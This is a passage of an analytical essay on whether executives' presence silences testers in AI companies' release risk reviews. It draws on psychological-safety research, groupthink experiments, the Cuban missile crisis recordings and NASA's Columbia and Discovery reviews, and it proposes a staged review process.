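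### Psychological safety and rank

Researchers usually measure psychological safety with a survey. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, used one to study rank in 23 neonatal intensive care units, which treat very sick newborns. Edmondson later said, in a talk published by the Rotman School of Management, that the survey was meant to assess how likely people were to speak up and ask for help, and that it didn't use the term "psychological safety". Slides hosted by Boston University (2023) give the results for 1,100 clinicians. Doctors felt safest, nurses less so, and respiratory therapists, who manage patients' breathing equipment, least of all.

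The gap between ranks was smaller in units with more inclusive leaders. Nembhard and Edmondson define leader inclusiveness as what leaders say and do to invite and appreciate other people's contributions. So a doctor who asks the respiratory therapist for an opinion, and takes the answer seriously, may partly offset the difference in status. This was a survey, so the influence could also run the other way, since leaders may find it easier to be inclusive with staff who already speak freely.

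According to slides from Boston University, psychological safety doesn't mean being nice, avoiding conflict, or always having one's ideas prevail. An AI company could therefore overrule a tester without making the review psychologically unsafe, provided the tester can object just as bluntly next time. The slides also place teams with high standards but little safety in an "anxiety zone".

### Newer studies in hospitals and a drug company

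Recent studies mostly find that leaders' behavior is related to speaking up, but the best-measured effects are small. For *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026), Traylor, Bell and colleagues watched 931 bedside rounds in one American neonatal unit. Trained observers rated from 1 to 5 how often the leaders shared information, invited input and kept good rapport. The researchers matched these ratings to 115 staff surveys, almost all from nurses.

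Each extra point on the score for leaders' behavior was associated with 0.16 more points of psychological safety and 0.13 more points of self-reported speaking up, both on five-point scales. Leaders' behavior accounted for only about 4% of the variation in either. This may be partly because safety was measured with just two questions, on whether the team would hold a mistake against someone and whether it was hard to ask for help. Answers to the two didn't agree well (a reliability of 0.53, when researchers usually want at least 0.7), and noise in a measure tends to make real relationships harder to detect. The design can't establish cause, although the paper concludes that leaders' behavior can improve safety and speaking up.

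Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, found much larger changes at a hospital in Cairo. They trained 70 head nurses in "just culture", an approach that separates honest mistakes from reckless behavior and tries to learn from the mistakes. Afterwards, the 400 staff nurses in the study described themselves as less silent and reported errors more often and more accurately. The researchers sensibly treated the increase in reports as an improvement rather than a sign of worse care. But the study had no comparison group, and the hospital was also working to meet national patient-safety requirements, which could have had the same effect.

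It is also unclear whether leaders affect candor through psychological safety at all. *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up behavior* (2026), a survey in thirteen Egyptian hospitals, found more speaking up among nurses who saw their leaders as willing to confront unsafe practices, but psychological safety did not significantly explain the link. Perhaps these nurses expected such leaders to act on what they heard, though the survey can't test this. If so, the belief that speaking up is futile would be the more important obstacle. There is little research on inclusive leaders in dangerous work. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare* (2025), a review of the field, includes only five studies of it.

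The largest randomized trial comes from the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) assigned about 1,000 teams with more than 7,000 employees to three groups. Managers in two of the groups received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks, along with a page of advice. One group's advice was about employees' personal needs and aspirations, and the other's was about removing obstacles to their work. Managers in the third group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

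The advice on personal needs raised psychological safety within teams by 2.2%. The advice on tasks had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Managers could ignore the emails, so better meetings probably have a larger effect than the trial measured. However, neither version made employees feel more able to speak their minds in the company as a whole. This is discouraging for AI companies, because testers' opinions in a risk review usually go to people outside their own team. In the trial's 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues also report that the approach worked particularly well for junior leaders, who are not the people who approve a model's release.

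### From a surgical mistake to a disputed probability

The students in the surgeon trial knew the instruction was wrong because they had just learned the correct order of the steps. A tester who puts a model's risk at 15% when the draft report gives 5% can't be nearly so sure. If the company released the model and nothing happened, that wouldn't prove the tester wrong.

Uncertainty could make the senior person's behavior matter more. One can add it to the model by including q, the chance that the concern is correct, so that someone speaks up if

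q × p × B > C.

Suppose that preventing the harm is worth 100 units, speaking up has a downside of 5, and there is a 30% chance of being heeded. Someone who is certain of a surgical mistake expects a benefit of 1 × 0.3 × 100 = 30, and speaks. A tester who is 15% sure expects 0.15 × 0.3 × 100 = 4.5, and stays quiet. If an executive asks for doubts and the chance of being heeded doubles, the tester's expected benefit rises to 9 and the tester speaks. If the executive is dismissive and the chance falls to 10%, the tester's expected benefit falls to 1.5, but the person who is certain still expects 10 and speaks.

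In this example, the senior person's manner determines whether the junior person speaks up in the doubtful case, but has no effect in the clear one. Real students were easily swayed even when the mistake was clear, so the example probably understates how unpleasant it is to contradict a surgeon. It still suggests that AI companies shouldn't find it reassuring that surgical errors are obvious. The Boston anesthesiologists also named uncertainty as a hurdle, even though they get feedback much faster than people assessing AI risks do.

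Other differences make it easier for a tester to speak up. An assistant in an operation has seconds to object and must refuse a direct order, while a tester usually has days, can phrase a doubt as a question, and can ask a colleague first. The anesthesiologists mentioned a second opinion as one of the things that helped them speak. But a tester can also compromise by understating a private estimate while still appearing to have raised a concern, whereas the students could only choose whether to cut.

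The stakes also differ, because no patient was in danger in the simulations and the students probably didn't expect one disagreement to affect their careers for years. An experiment at an investment bank resembles an AI review more closely. *How leaders can get their teams to push back* (Moore, 2024) describes how leaders at 43 risk meetings there secretly backed the idea they thought worst.

The senior person was in the room in all of these trials. Between the two groups of students, the share who objected differed by more than 50 percentage points depending on what the surgeon said, so the surgeon's presence alone can't explain the silence in the discouraged group. It might explain some of the silence in the encouraged group, where 5 of 28 students didn't speak up, but those students may also have been confused or forgotten the steps.

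Burtscher and colleagues (2020) came closest to varying whether a senior person was present. They recorded 39 teams (78 nurses, residents and consultants in total) in simulated emergencies where more senior people could join partway through. Changes in hierarchy had no significant effect on how often the nurses spoke up. But a nurse working with a resident already has a doctor present before the consultant arrives, so the study tested the effect of adding a more senior person rather than the effect of having no senior person there.

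An executive can easily leave a launch review, whereas a surgeon can't leave an operation, so companies can test whether people are more candid when the senior person is absent. A company could run practice reviews with a planted flaw and assign testers at random to an encouraging executive, a neutral one, or none. If testers reported the flaw as often to the encouraging executive as with no executive there, the company could keep its executives in the room and train them to be encouraging. Detecting a difference between reporting rates of 80% and 60% would take about 80 testers in each group, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

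## Kennedy's absence from his advisers' meetings, and experiments on leaders

Recordings of President John F. Kennedy's advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 contradict most of the best-known story about a leader leaving the room to get franker advice. His brother Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, wrote that the president stayed away from some of the meetings so that his advisers would argue freely, and management courses such as Saylor Academy's *Introduction and Overview* still include the story. The experiments that people often cite alongside it compare ways of leading a meeting rather than the effects of attending and staying away.

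### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces quickly defeated them. According to Janis's *Groupthink*, Kennedy asked more skeptical questions than anyone else but let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once, instead of asking whether others shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked everyone to vote for or against the plan except Arthur Schlesinger, the only person there he knew had serious misgivings.

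Schlesinger had already sent Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, a memo with strong objections. In the meetings he raised only what he later called "a few timid questions". The memo carried his name and went to the president, so neither attribution nor rank can explain why he was blunter on paper. Something about the meetings themselves must have inhibited him, though it could have been the other advisers as much as the president. Schlesinger himself blamed "the circumstances of the discussion".

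Kennedy's views also discouraged dissent outside the meetings. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside, told him that "the President has made up his mind", and asked him not to push his objections further. Keeping the president out of the meetings would not have prevented that conversation. Three officials outside the group, including Rusk's own intelligence chief, also had strong objections, but Rusk didn't pass them on. Those officials needed more access to Kennedy, which his absence from the meetings would not have given them.

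### What the recordings show

Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, after his death. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited and completed it. "Personalities change when the President is present," Robert Kennedy wrote, adding that even strong men often recommend what they think the president wants to hear. He called his brother's decision to stay away from meetings of his advisers wise.

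Stern, in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this account of the president's attendance "demonstrably false". Stern was the historian at the Kennedy Library and heard the secret recordings while they were still classified. He found that the president missed sessions only when he was campaigning outside Washington, and kept to his campaign schedule to avoid revealing the crisis. The JFK Library's calendar shows that he went to Connecticut on the afternoon of October 17 and to Cleveland, Springfield and Chicago on October 19, returning the next day. A list of meetings from History in Pieces notes another absence on November 16, but by then the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the missiles.

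So the advisers did sometimes meet without the president, and they could have been franker on those days whatever his reason for leaving. We can't check this against the recordings, because the library's calendar lists no tapes for October 17 or 20. His second trip also may not have freed the advisers from his influence. According to History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, he met the Joint Chiefs of Staff on October 19 to tell them what he had decided, not to consult them. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, was also one of the regular advisers, so at least one person in the group presumably knew what the president wanted.

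The tapes do show that advisers disagreed with Kennedy to his face. Miller Center's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists fourteen advisers in the room with him on October 18. In an exchange quoted by History News Network, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy lectured him about "your whole posture" and predicted that he would end up invading Cuba whether or not he declared war. Later in the crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers almost unanimously urged him to refuse, but he secretly accepted.

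This is good evidence that a powerful person's presence doesn't always silence people, but it comes from cabinet members and generals, who were used to arguing with presidents. A recording also doesn't capture the doubts that people kept to themselves, and some opinions may have been safer to voice than others. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) argues that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser to punish him for favoring a peaceful solution without a naval blockade. An adviser who saw this could have kept demanding tougher action at little risk, but might have hesitated to urge restraint.

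Robert Kennedy was also unreliable on other points. History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* compares several of his claims with the tapes. He wrote that the advisers had no rank among themselves and that Rusk often couldn't attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. He presented himself as an early supporter of a blockade, but he had kept pressing for an invasion. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his memoir. His remark about personalities changing may still be right, and Stern calls it perceptive. But it is one man's observation, and the missile crisis can't serve as a successful test of it.

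### Groupthink and its leadership condition

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from the Bay of Pigs and other failures, and used the missile crisis as an example of a group that avoided it. In his theory, certain conditions make a close-knit group seek agreement. Members then censor themselves, put pressure on dissenters and take silence for consent, so the group considers too few options and neglects the risks of the one it prefers. The conditions include isolation from outsiders, stress, and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, meaning that the leader pushes a favored solution instead of inviting alternatives.

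Janis called groupthink a "non-deliberate suppression of critical thought", in which members come to believe what the group believes. A private poll would then find little difference between what they think and what they say. Schlesinger's silence was different, because he knew he disagreed. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, which found that members in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had likewise agreed in public without being persuaded in private.

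McCauley also divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The advisers first agreed quickly that they needed a tough military response, a decision he classified as groupthink, and then debated carefully what form it should take. If he is right, the same president and largely the same advisers reached a hasty consensus and held a real debate within days, so it is hard to attribute the quality of the debate to whether Kennedy attended.

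In his essay, Janis recommended nine ways to prevent groupthink. He wanted leaders to start without stating a preference, accept criticism of their own judgments, and ask every member to act as a critic. He also suggested splitting the group into subgroups under different chairs, and holding a "second-chance" meeting where everyone airs their remaining doubts before the final choice. None of the nine recommendations was for the leader to leave. Subgroups would sometimes meet without the leader, but their main purpose was to produce independent opinions for the full group to compare.

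Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, drew on later evidence from declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs, and concluded that Janis had exaggerated how much group dynamics contributed to the failures. In Kramer's account, Presidents Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage they might suffer. If so, a more outspoken Schlesinger might have changed nothing, since Kennedy had read his memo and gone ahead anyway. The Bay of Pigs would then be partly a case of a leader overruling advice, like OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update.

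The leadership condition has held up better than most of the theory. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten historical decisions with an ideal profile of groupthink. Esser reports that they found strong links between a group's tendency to seek agreement and faults in its structure and procedures, a category that includes biased leadership. The closeness of the group mattered little. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, likewise found that faulty decisions tended to occur where there was no tradition of impartial leadership.

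Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, agree that this condition has the most consistent support, but they think some of that support is circular. A leader who promotes one option and cuts off discussion of the others has, almost by definition, led a group that considered too few options. Researchers who know that a decision ended badly may also be quicker to conclude that the group made it badly. Experiments avoid this hindsight problem because researchers assign the leadership style before anyone knows the result.

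### Experiments on directive leaders

In 1977, Matie Flowers asked teams of undergraduates to solve a crisis involving a school's staff. She trained some leaders to be open and others to be closed, pressing for their own solution and a unanimous decision. She also varied whether the team members already knew each other. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no difference, although Janis had considered a group's closeness essential.

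Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment is more informative about candor. Teams of students worked on a hypothetical business problem under either a directive or a participative leader. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and tended to accept the leader's choice if the leader stated it early. But according to Esser, members of those teams privately agreed less with the solution they had accepted. An AI company would need to measure this gap between private and stated judgments, which appeared even though the leaders had no power over the students' careers.

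Leana also found more self-censorship in teams whose members had not worked together before, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Assembling a new review panel for each model might therefore make the panel's members less candid rather than more independent.

Other experiments on leaders mostly had similar results. In one by Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith, teams shared fewer facts if their leader had a strong desire for power. Esser also describes an exception, a study by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari. Teams in that study dissented less when leaders promoted their own solution, but they considered more alternatives. A leader's proposal may sometimes give people something to improve on, even if they are reluctant to criticize it.

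Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, examined which facts reach a discussion in the first place. Groups brought up information that every member had earlier, and more often, than information that only one member had. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that six reviewers attend a meeting, and that each has a 30% chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know. The chance that the fact comes up is then

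known to all six: 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%  
known to one: 30%.

If a domineering executive reduces each person's chance of mentioning a fact to 20%, the chance that the fact comes up falls by about a sixth, to about 74%, when everyone knows it, and by a third, to 20%, when only one person does. In an AI risk review, the fact known to one person might be the virologist's doubt about a test that nobody else understands. The meeting could still seem lively, because people would go on discussing the concerns they share.

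Participative leaders drew out more information of both kinds in the experiment. But directive leaders were more likely to repeat information that had been mentioned, especially if only one member had it at the start. Repetition helps because a group can easily pass over a remark it hears only once. How leadership style affected the quality of the decision also depended on what the leader knew beforehand. An executive who understands the virologist's remark and returns to it may do more good than a friendly chair who doesn't follow it up.

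### Leaders who feel powerful

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested whether a leader's own sense of power makes a team communicate less. In three experiments, some leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, while the others wrote about grocery shopping or wrote nothing. The teams had to pool what they knew to climb a simulated Mount Everest, solve a murder or choose a chief financial officer. The table compares leaders who felt powerful with the others.

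| Task | Teams compared | Leader's share of the talking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest climb | 20 | 33% if powerful, 19% if not | Teams reached 59% of their goals, against 76% |
| Murder mystery | 24 | 42% if powerful, 33% if not | 25% of teams found the murderer, against 75% |
| Hiring decision | 18 | 35% if powerful, 24% if not | No team chose the best candidate, against 56% |

In the murder mystery, all three team members had the same 45 clues, and each also had two or three that the others lacked. Members learned an average of 4.2 of the 8 unshared clues under a leader who felt powerful, compared with 5.4 under other leaders. Teams whose leader felt powerful also rated their communication as less open. The researchers concluded that leaders who feel powerful talk too much and so convey that they don't value other opinions.

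The murder mystery experiment also included 24 teams in which nobody wore a "LEADER" name tag. In those teams, feeling powerful made no significant difference, apparently because teammates didn't defer to someone who was only acting like a leader. About 58% of them found the murderer, compared with 50% of all the teams with a tagged leader, a difference too small to mean much with so few teams. On average, then, having a formal leader present did little harm, but teams did worse when that leader also felt powerful, as most executives in a launch review probably do.

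In the hiring experiment, the researchers gave some leaders a short note saying that each member had something unique to contribute and that getting everyone's views could be critical. With the note, 50% to 60% of teams chose the best candidate, whether or not the leader felt powerful. The note would be a very easy remedy to apply if it worked on real executives. However, the evidence that the note changed the effect of power on the team's decision fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

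The true effects are probably smaller than reported. The 25% and 75% in the murder mystery are three and nine teams out of twelve. Members estimated how much their leader had talked after the discussion ended, so a frustrating meeting could have affected their answers. Harvard also found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so an independent replication would be especially valuable. Leana's results and those of Larson and colleagues don't depend on this paper, and they support the weaker claim that dominant leaders get less information from a group.

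### Challenging a manager in public and in private

Maryland Smith's *Have Something To Say?* (2021) summarizes research by Sofya Isaakyan, Elad Sherf, Subra Tangirala and Hannes Guenter, which found that managers were less willing to endorse employees' ideas and concerns raised in a meeting than in private. A public challenge made managers feel that they were losing control and looking inept, especially when they were not close to the employee.

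The research measured managers' reactions rather than employees' candor, but employees can learn from those reactions. If a tester contradicts a vice-president in a launch review and gets a cold response, the other testers in the room may become less willing to speak up. A private conversation spares the vice-president embarrassment and may get the concern a fairer hearing. It also leaves no witnesses, so the vice-president can more easily forget the concern unless the tester follows up with a short written note.

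Private conversations also favor people who already have access. Tangirala points out that employees outside a manager's inner circle can usually speak to the manager only in public meetings. An executive who stops attending reviews but still welcomes private conversations may keep hearing from trusted deputies and lose contact with the junior staff who ran the tests. The executive could avoid this by arranging short individual meetings with the testers, including those who haven't asked for one.

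*Endorsing voice behavior can be as devastating as rejecting it* (Guzman, Tempesta Fernández and Hamstra, 2025) found that managers can discourage a person who makes a suggestion even when they approve it, if they do so with a hint of anger. An executive who snaps "fine, we'll delay the launch" at a tester who asked for the delay may hear less from that tester next time.

Praise can also lead people to stay quiet. Psych Safety's *Enviable Support* describes a 2026 paper with one experiment and three field studies. Employees whose ideas got more support than their colleagues' worried about envy, and some who avoid friction to protect themselves responded by staying quiet. Psychological safety did not explain this effect. These employees hold back because of their peers, so removing the executive would help only if it also stopped the favoritism.

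Leaders can also let someone dissent without taking the dissent seriously. Janis recounts how President Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers, a critic of the Vietnam War, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers could keep objecting as long as he didn't question the group's basic assumptions or take his doubts outside it. Executives at an AI company could likewise stop listening to a tester who objects to every launch, even if the tester is fully candid and they attend every meeting.

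### Whether executives should attend

The main argument against executives attending is that people may adjust their opinions to what they think an executive wants, as Robert Kennedy said, even if the executive doesn't threaten anyone. Executives also take up time. If a leader's share of a one-hour meeting rises from 19% to 33%, as in the Everest experiment, everyone else loses about eight minutes, and the quietest tester might have spoken in that time. Finally, a public setting gives the executive a reason to defend the launch plan instead of considering objections to it.

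Absence can't remove these influences if the executive's opinion is already known. Paul 't Hart's study of the Iran-Contra affair, which Esser summarizes, described officials who complied in advance with what they thought President Reagan wanted. Testers who know that the chief executive has promised a launch date could do the same even if the executive doesn't attend their meetings. For absence to help, the executive also has to avoid revealing the preferred outcome beforehand, which is difficult when the company has announced the product.

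The best argument for attendance is that executives hear doubts before anyone has softened them. Rusk's failure to pass on three officials' objections shows how much a leader can miss by relying on a subordinate. Executives can also ask about things they couldn't learn from a summary, such as how often a dangerous behavior occurred or what result would change the tester's mind. The answers may show that a concern is weaker than it sounded, which also helps the company.

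Attendance also makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them. After Google released Bard, outsiders could not establish whether senior leaders had seen the reviewers' recommendation to block it. There would be no doubt if those leaders had been in the meeting where the reviewers gave it. An executive who is known to have heard a warning has a reason to act on it or explain why not. But an executive who wants to remain ignorant could be tempted to stay away, so a company that excuses its leaders from reviews for the sake of candor should require them to read the testers' own words and sign to confirm they have done so.

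The missile trade shows another benefit of having the leader attend. If Kennedy had stayed away and received only a recommendation, nearly all his advisers would have told him to refuse Khrushchev's offer. Because he attended, he could question their reasons and explain his own before deciding against their advice. He might have rejected a written recommendation too, but a leader who sees only the conclusion has less information to decide with. In an AI company, the executive could be the one who is more worried than the staff.

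Marceline Kroon and colleagues tested the effect of making group members accountable for a decision. Esser reports that accountable groups found it harder to agree, and that their members tried more often to influence the outcome and were less willing to take risks. A second experiment found similar effects in groups of men but not of women. These results suggest that making people answerable for their opinions can sometimes produce more argument, though both sides of this debate tend to assume it makes people cautious. However, being accountable for a decision is different from having one's boss watch.

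A company doesn't have to choose between having executives at every discussion and having them at none. It could hold the review in stages:

1. Testers write down their own estimates and main doubts before any discussion.
2. They meet without executives, under a chair who has no stake in the launch date, and keep a list of every unresolved doubt.
3. Executives read the original notes and then join a second meeting, where they ask questions and give their own opinions last.
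4. Anyone whose estimate is far from the group's can speak to the decision-maker alone before the final decision.

This would take longer, and Janis conceded that open debate can do harm when a crisis needs an immediate answer. Most model releases are not such emergencies, although competition can make them feel that way. The company could also use the list from the second stage as a rough check on its executives' influence. If a doubt was on the list but nobody mentioned it once the executives arrived, the chair could ask the tester privately whether someone had resolved it or it had become harder to raise.

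## NASA's reviews during Columbia's last flight and before Discovery's 2006 launch

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, NASA engineers discussed a possible danger among themselves, and a manager summarized their findings for the people in charge. Most of the engineers' doubts never reached those people, and all seven astronauts died. In 2006, two senior officials opposed launching another shuttle, Discovery, in front of NASA's head, who overruled them. In both cases, managers had to make decisions based on uncertain engineering evidence and under schedule pressure, much as an AI company does before a release.

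### The foam strike and the requests for images

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles per hour. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, which had until January 24 to report to the Mission Evaluation Room, an engineering support office. That office reported to the Mission Management Team, the senior group overseeing the flight, which Linda Ham chaired.

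The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing from the ground or by satellite. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), staff made three requests through different managers. On January 22, Ham heard that someone had contacted the Defense Department, and she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None said they did, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analyzing the strike.

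The team then learned that it would get images only if it had a "mandatory need" for them. When investigators later asked members what that meant, most of them shrugged. Members also mistook the refusal for a final answer to their own request, though it was partly a response to someone else's. In an interview with Levin (2008), in *The Insider Who Knew*, the team's NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, compares the requirement to hearing a car crash outside and having to decide whether to call an ambulance before being allowed to look out of the window.

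Ham's explanations for dropping the request differ. According to notes from the time, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, she said NASA couldn't do anything about any damage it saw. In NASA's *Press Roundtable STS-107 Mission Management* (2003), a transcript from that July, she said she had been willing to ask for outside help but couldn't find out who wanted it. If she did think nothing could help the crew, she was probably wrong, because NASA later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week.

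On the day of the refusal, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling it wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011) recalls that engineers were not supposed to e-mail senior managers. It also quotes a message he received from the engineering organization's side: "I integrate information down, not upward."

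### From forty minutes to three

On January 23, the team discussed adding a slide to its presentation to say that it still wanted images, but eventually dropped the idea. At seven the next morning it briefed the Mission Evaluation Room for 40 minutes. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway.

The team had estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted that the foam would have dug deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, though those tests had used tiny pieces of debris. They told the Mission Evaluation Room that they were very unsure where the foam had hit and whether the model applied, and concluded that their analysis didn't show a danger to the flight.

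Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting evidence, later studied one of the slides. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to predict too much damage. The slide gave the foam's size only at the bottom, as about 640 times that of the test pieces (the true figure was closer to 400). *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) quotes Tufte calling what management received "a double filtering", a summary of a report that was already more optimistic than its own data.

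An hour after the briefing, Don McCormack, the Mission Evaluation Room manager, described the findings to Ham's group in about three minutes, without the slides. The table shows how the warning changed.

| Stage | Who received it | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Rocha's unsent e-mail, January 22 | One colleague | Severe damage could present "potentially grave hazards" |
| Team's briefing, January 24 | Mission Evaluation Room | The analysis shows no danger, but it is very uncertain |
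| McCormack's summary, an hour later | Mission Management Team | Possibly significant tile damage, "a lot of uncertainty", no safety issue so far |
| End of the same discussion | Mission Management Team | A repair job after landing |
| Official minutes | Anyone who missed the meeting | No mention of the foam strike |

McCormack did mention the uncertainty before the discussion began. Ham then asked whether the lack of a burn-through meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack agreed, but soon added there could be significant tile damage. "What do you mean by that?" she asked, and he explained that a whole tile might be missing. She asked whether this would affect only the work between flights, and he said, "Right." After a tile expert she trusted agreed, she summed up and asked if there were any questions.

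Ham was right to ask for an explanation, but otherwise she mostly asked McCormack to confirm a reassuring conclusion. At the start of the meeting, an official had also reported telling the astronauts that there were "no concerns" about the strike. Anyone who objected would have had to contradict the chair, the expert and what NASA had already told the crew.

Ham had received a much blunter answer to a more open question, which she e-mailed to two managers on January 22. She asked whether they could say that no lost foam would ever endanger the shuttle. One of the managers, Lambert Austin, began his reply with "NO" and explained that foam damage could destroy part of the structure during re-entry. He was candid even though his name was on the message and Ham outranked him. However, Austin was also a senior manager, and he was correcting a general claim rather than saying that this crew was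 in danger.

The engineers also made mistakes. Rocha faults the team for not stressing the uncertainty clearly enough in its final assessment, and for not doing a short calculation with Newton's second law. The calculation would have shown that the foam hit with thousands of pounds of force, more than the panels on the wing's front edge could withstand. Changing who attended the meetings would have corrected that error only if someone there had thought to do the calculation.

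By January 26, Rocha had spoken with two Boeing analysts and become more comfortable with the team's work. He wrote to his managers that the last case the team had analyzed posed no safety issue. The next day, a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that the strike as a whole posed no safety issue. They all did, even though most structural engineers at the center still wanted images. The manager hadn't asked about the evidence, so an engineer could honestly agree that the analysis showed no danger while thinking that nobody should rely on it.

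### Why Rocha didn't speak, and what his silence explains

Rocha attended the January 24 meeting but did not raise his concerns. When ABC News asked him why, he said, "I just couldn't do it," according to HSTalks' recorded lecture *How psychological safety might have prevented the Columbia Space Shuttle disaster*. He held a hand above his head to show Ham's position and lowered it to his lap to show his own. Ham was at least two levels above him, and about 35 people were at the meeting.

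Rocha's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a senior person's presence can silence someone, but he gave it after a disaster, and he had other reasons to stay quiet. Managers had already refused the images, so another request may have seemed futile. To speak up, he would also have had to cast doubt on his own team's finding. Other team members told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had expected ridicule from peers as well as managers. An anonymous engineer told Wald and Schwartz that at NASA "the humiliation factor always runs high".

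If Ham had missed the meeting, Rocha might have spoken, but Ham had the power to reopen the request and would not have heard him. Having her at the seven o'clock briefing would probably have helped more. She would have heard the engineers explain their doubts for 40 minutes, and she might have seen from the crowd in the hallway how worried they were.

Most of the other times the warning was weakened or left out, Ham was not in the room. The chain of command explains the unsent e-mail better than her presence does, and the time limit explains much of what McCormack left out. Staff also softened bad news among themselves. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, simulated landings with two flat tires, in case heat had entered through the damaged wing. He circulated his favorable results widely but sent the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

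NASA's managers had also reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose every engineer honestly reports a 5% chance of fatal damage. Managers who act only on dangers that are more likely than not won't order images of the shuttle. If they instead want to be 99.9% sure that the crew is safe, they will order the images, though the engineers are equally candid in both cases. An AI company that requires its testers to prove a model is dangerous can therefore ignore a real risk even when they are fully candid.

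Senior people can hold back too. During the flight, Ham privately described NASA's reasons for launching the previous mission despite an earlier foam strike as "lousy". She and her boss, Ron Dittemore, had attended the review that accepted those reasons, and neither had questioned them. NASA was then trying to launch a part of the space station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule may have begun to influence how managers treated foam strikes.

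### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

NASA didn't fly another shuttle until July 2005, when Discovery's tank also shed a large piece of foam. According to The New York Times' *For NASA, Misjudgments Led to Latest Shuttle Woes* (2005), the foam came from a part called the PAL ramp, which had no known foam loss since 1983. NASA removed that part before the next flight but left smaller pieces of foam, called ice/frost ramps, which could also break off.

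NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, attended the June 2006 flight readiness review for Discovery's next launch. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, declared themselves "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ice/frost ramps first. They recorded their objections on the Certificate of Flight Readiness, which senior officials sign before a launch, but Griffin overruled them.

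Griffin publicly explained that he had decided to launch because he thought the foam mainly threatened the vehicle and the shuttle program rather than the crew. The astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found serious damage, shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle came for them. Columbia's crew could not have reached the station. He also argued that a long delay would create new schedule pressure by leaving less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese still disagreed about the launch, but accepted his decision because the crew would have somewhere to shelter. Discovery took off on July 4 and landed safely on July 17.

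O'Connor had also been in charge of safety during Columbia's flight. When a colleague raised the possibility of getting images from the military, he said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. The same man took a very different position in 2006, so a bolder personality can't explain the change. He had seen the consequences of deferring, but NASA had also changed the conditions in which he worked.

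### What made named dissent possible

Independence was probably the most important of those changes. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program paid for much of the safety work meant to check it and could decide how much to buy. One safety manager at NASA's Johnson Space Center was in effect expected to assess his own activities independently. After the accident, NASA set up an independent technical authority and a separate engineering and safety organization. In 2006, O'Connor and Scolese answered to Griffin, not to the shuttle program's managers. Griffin could still have punished them, but their job was to give him their own view.

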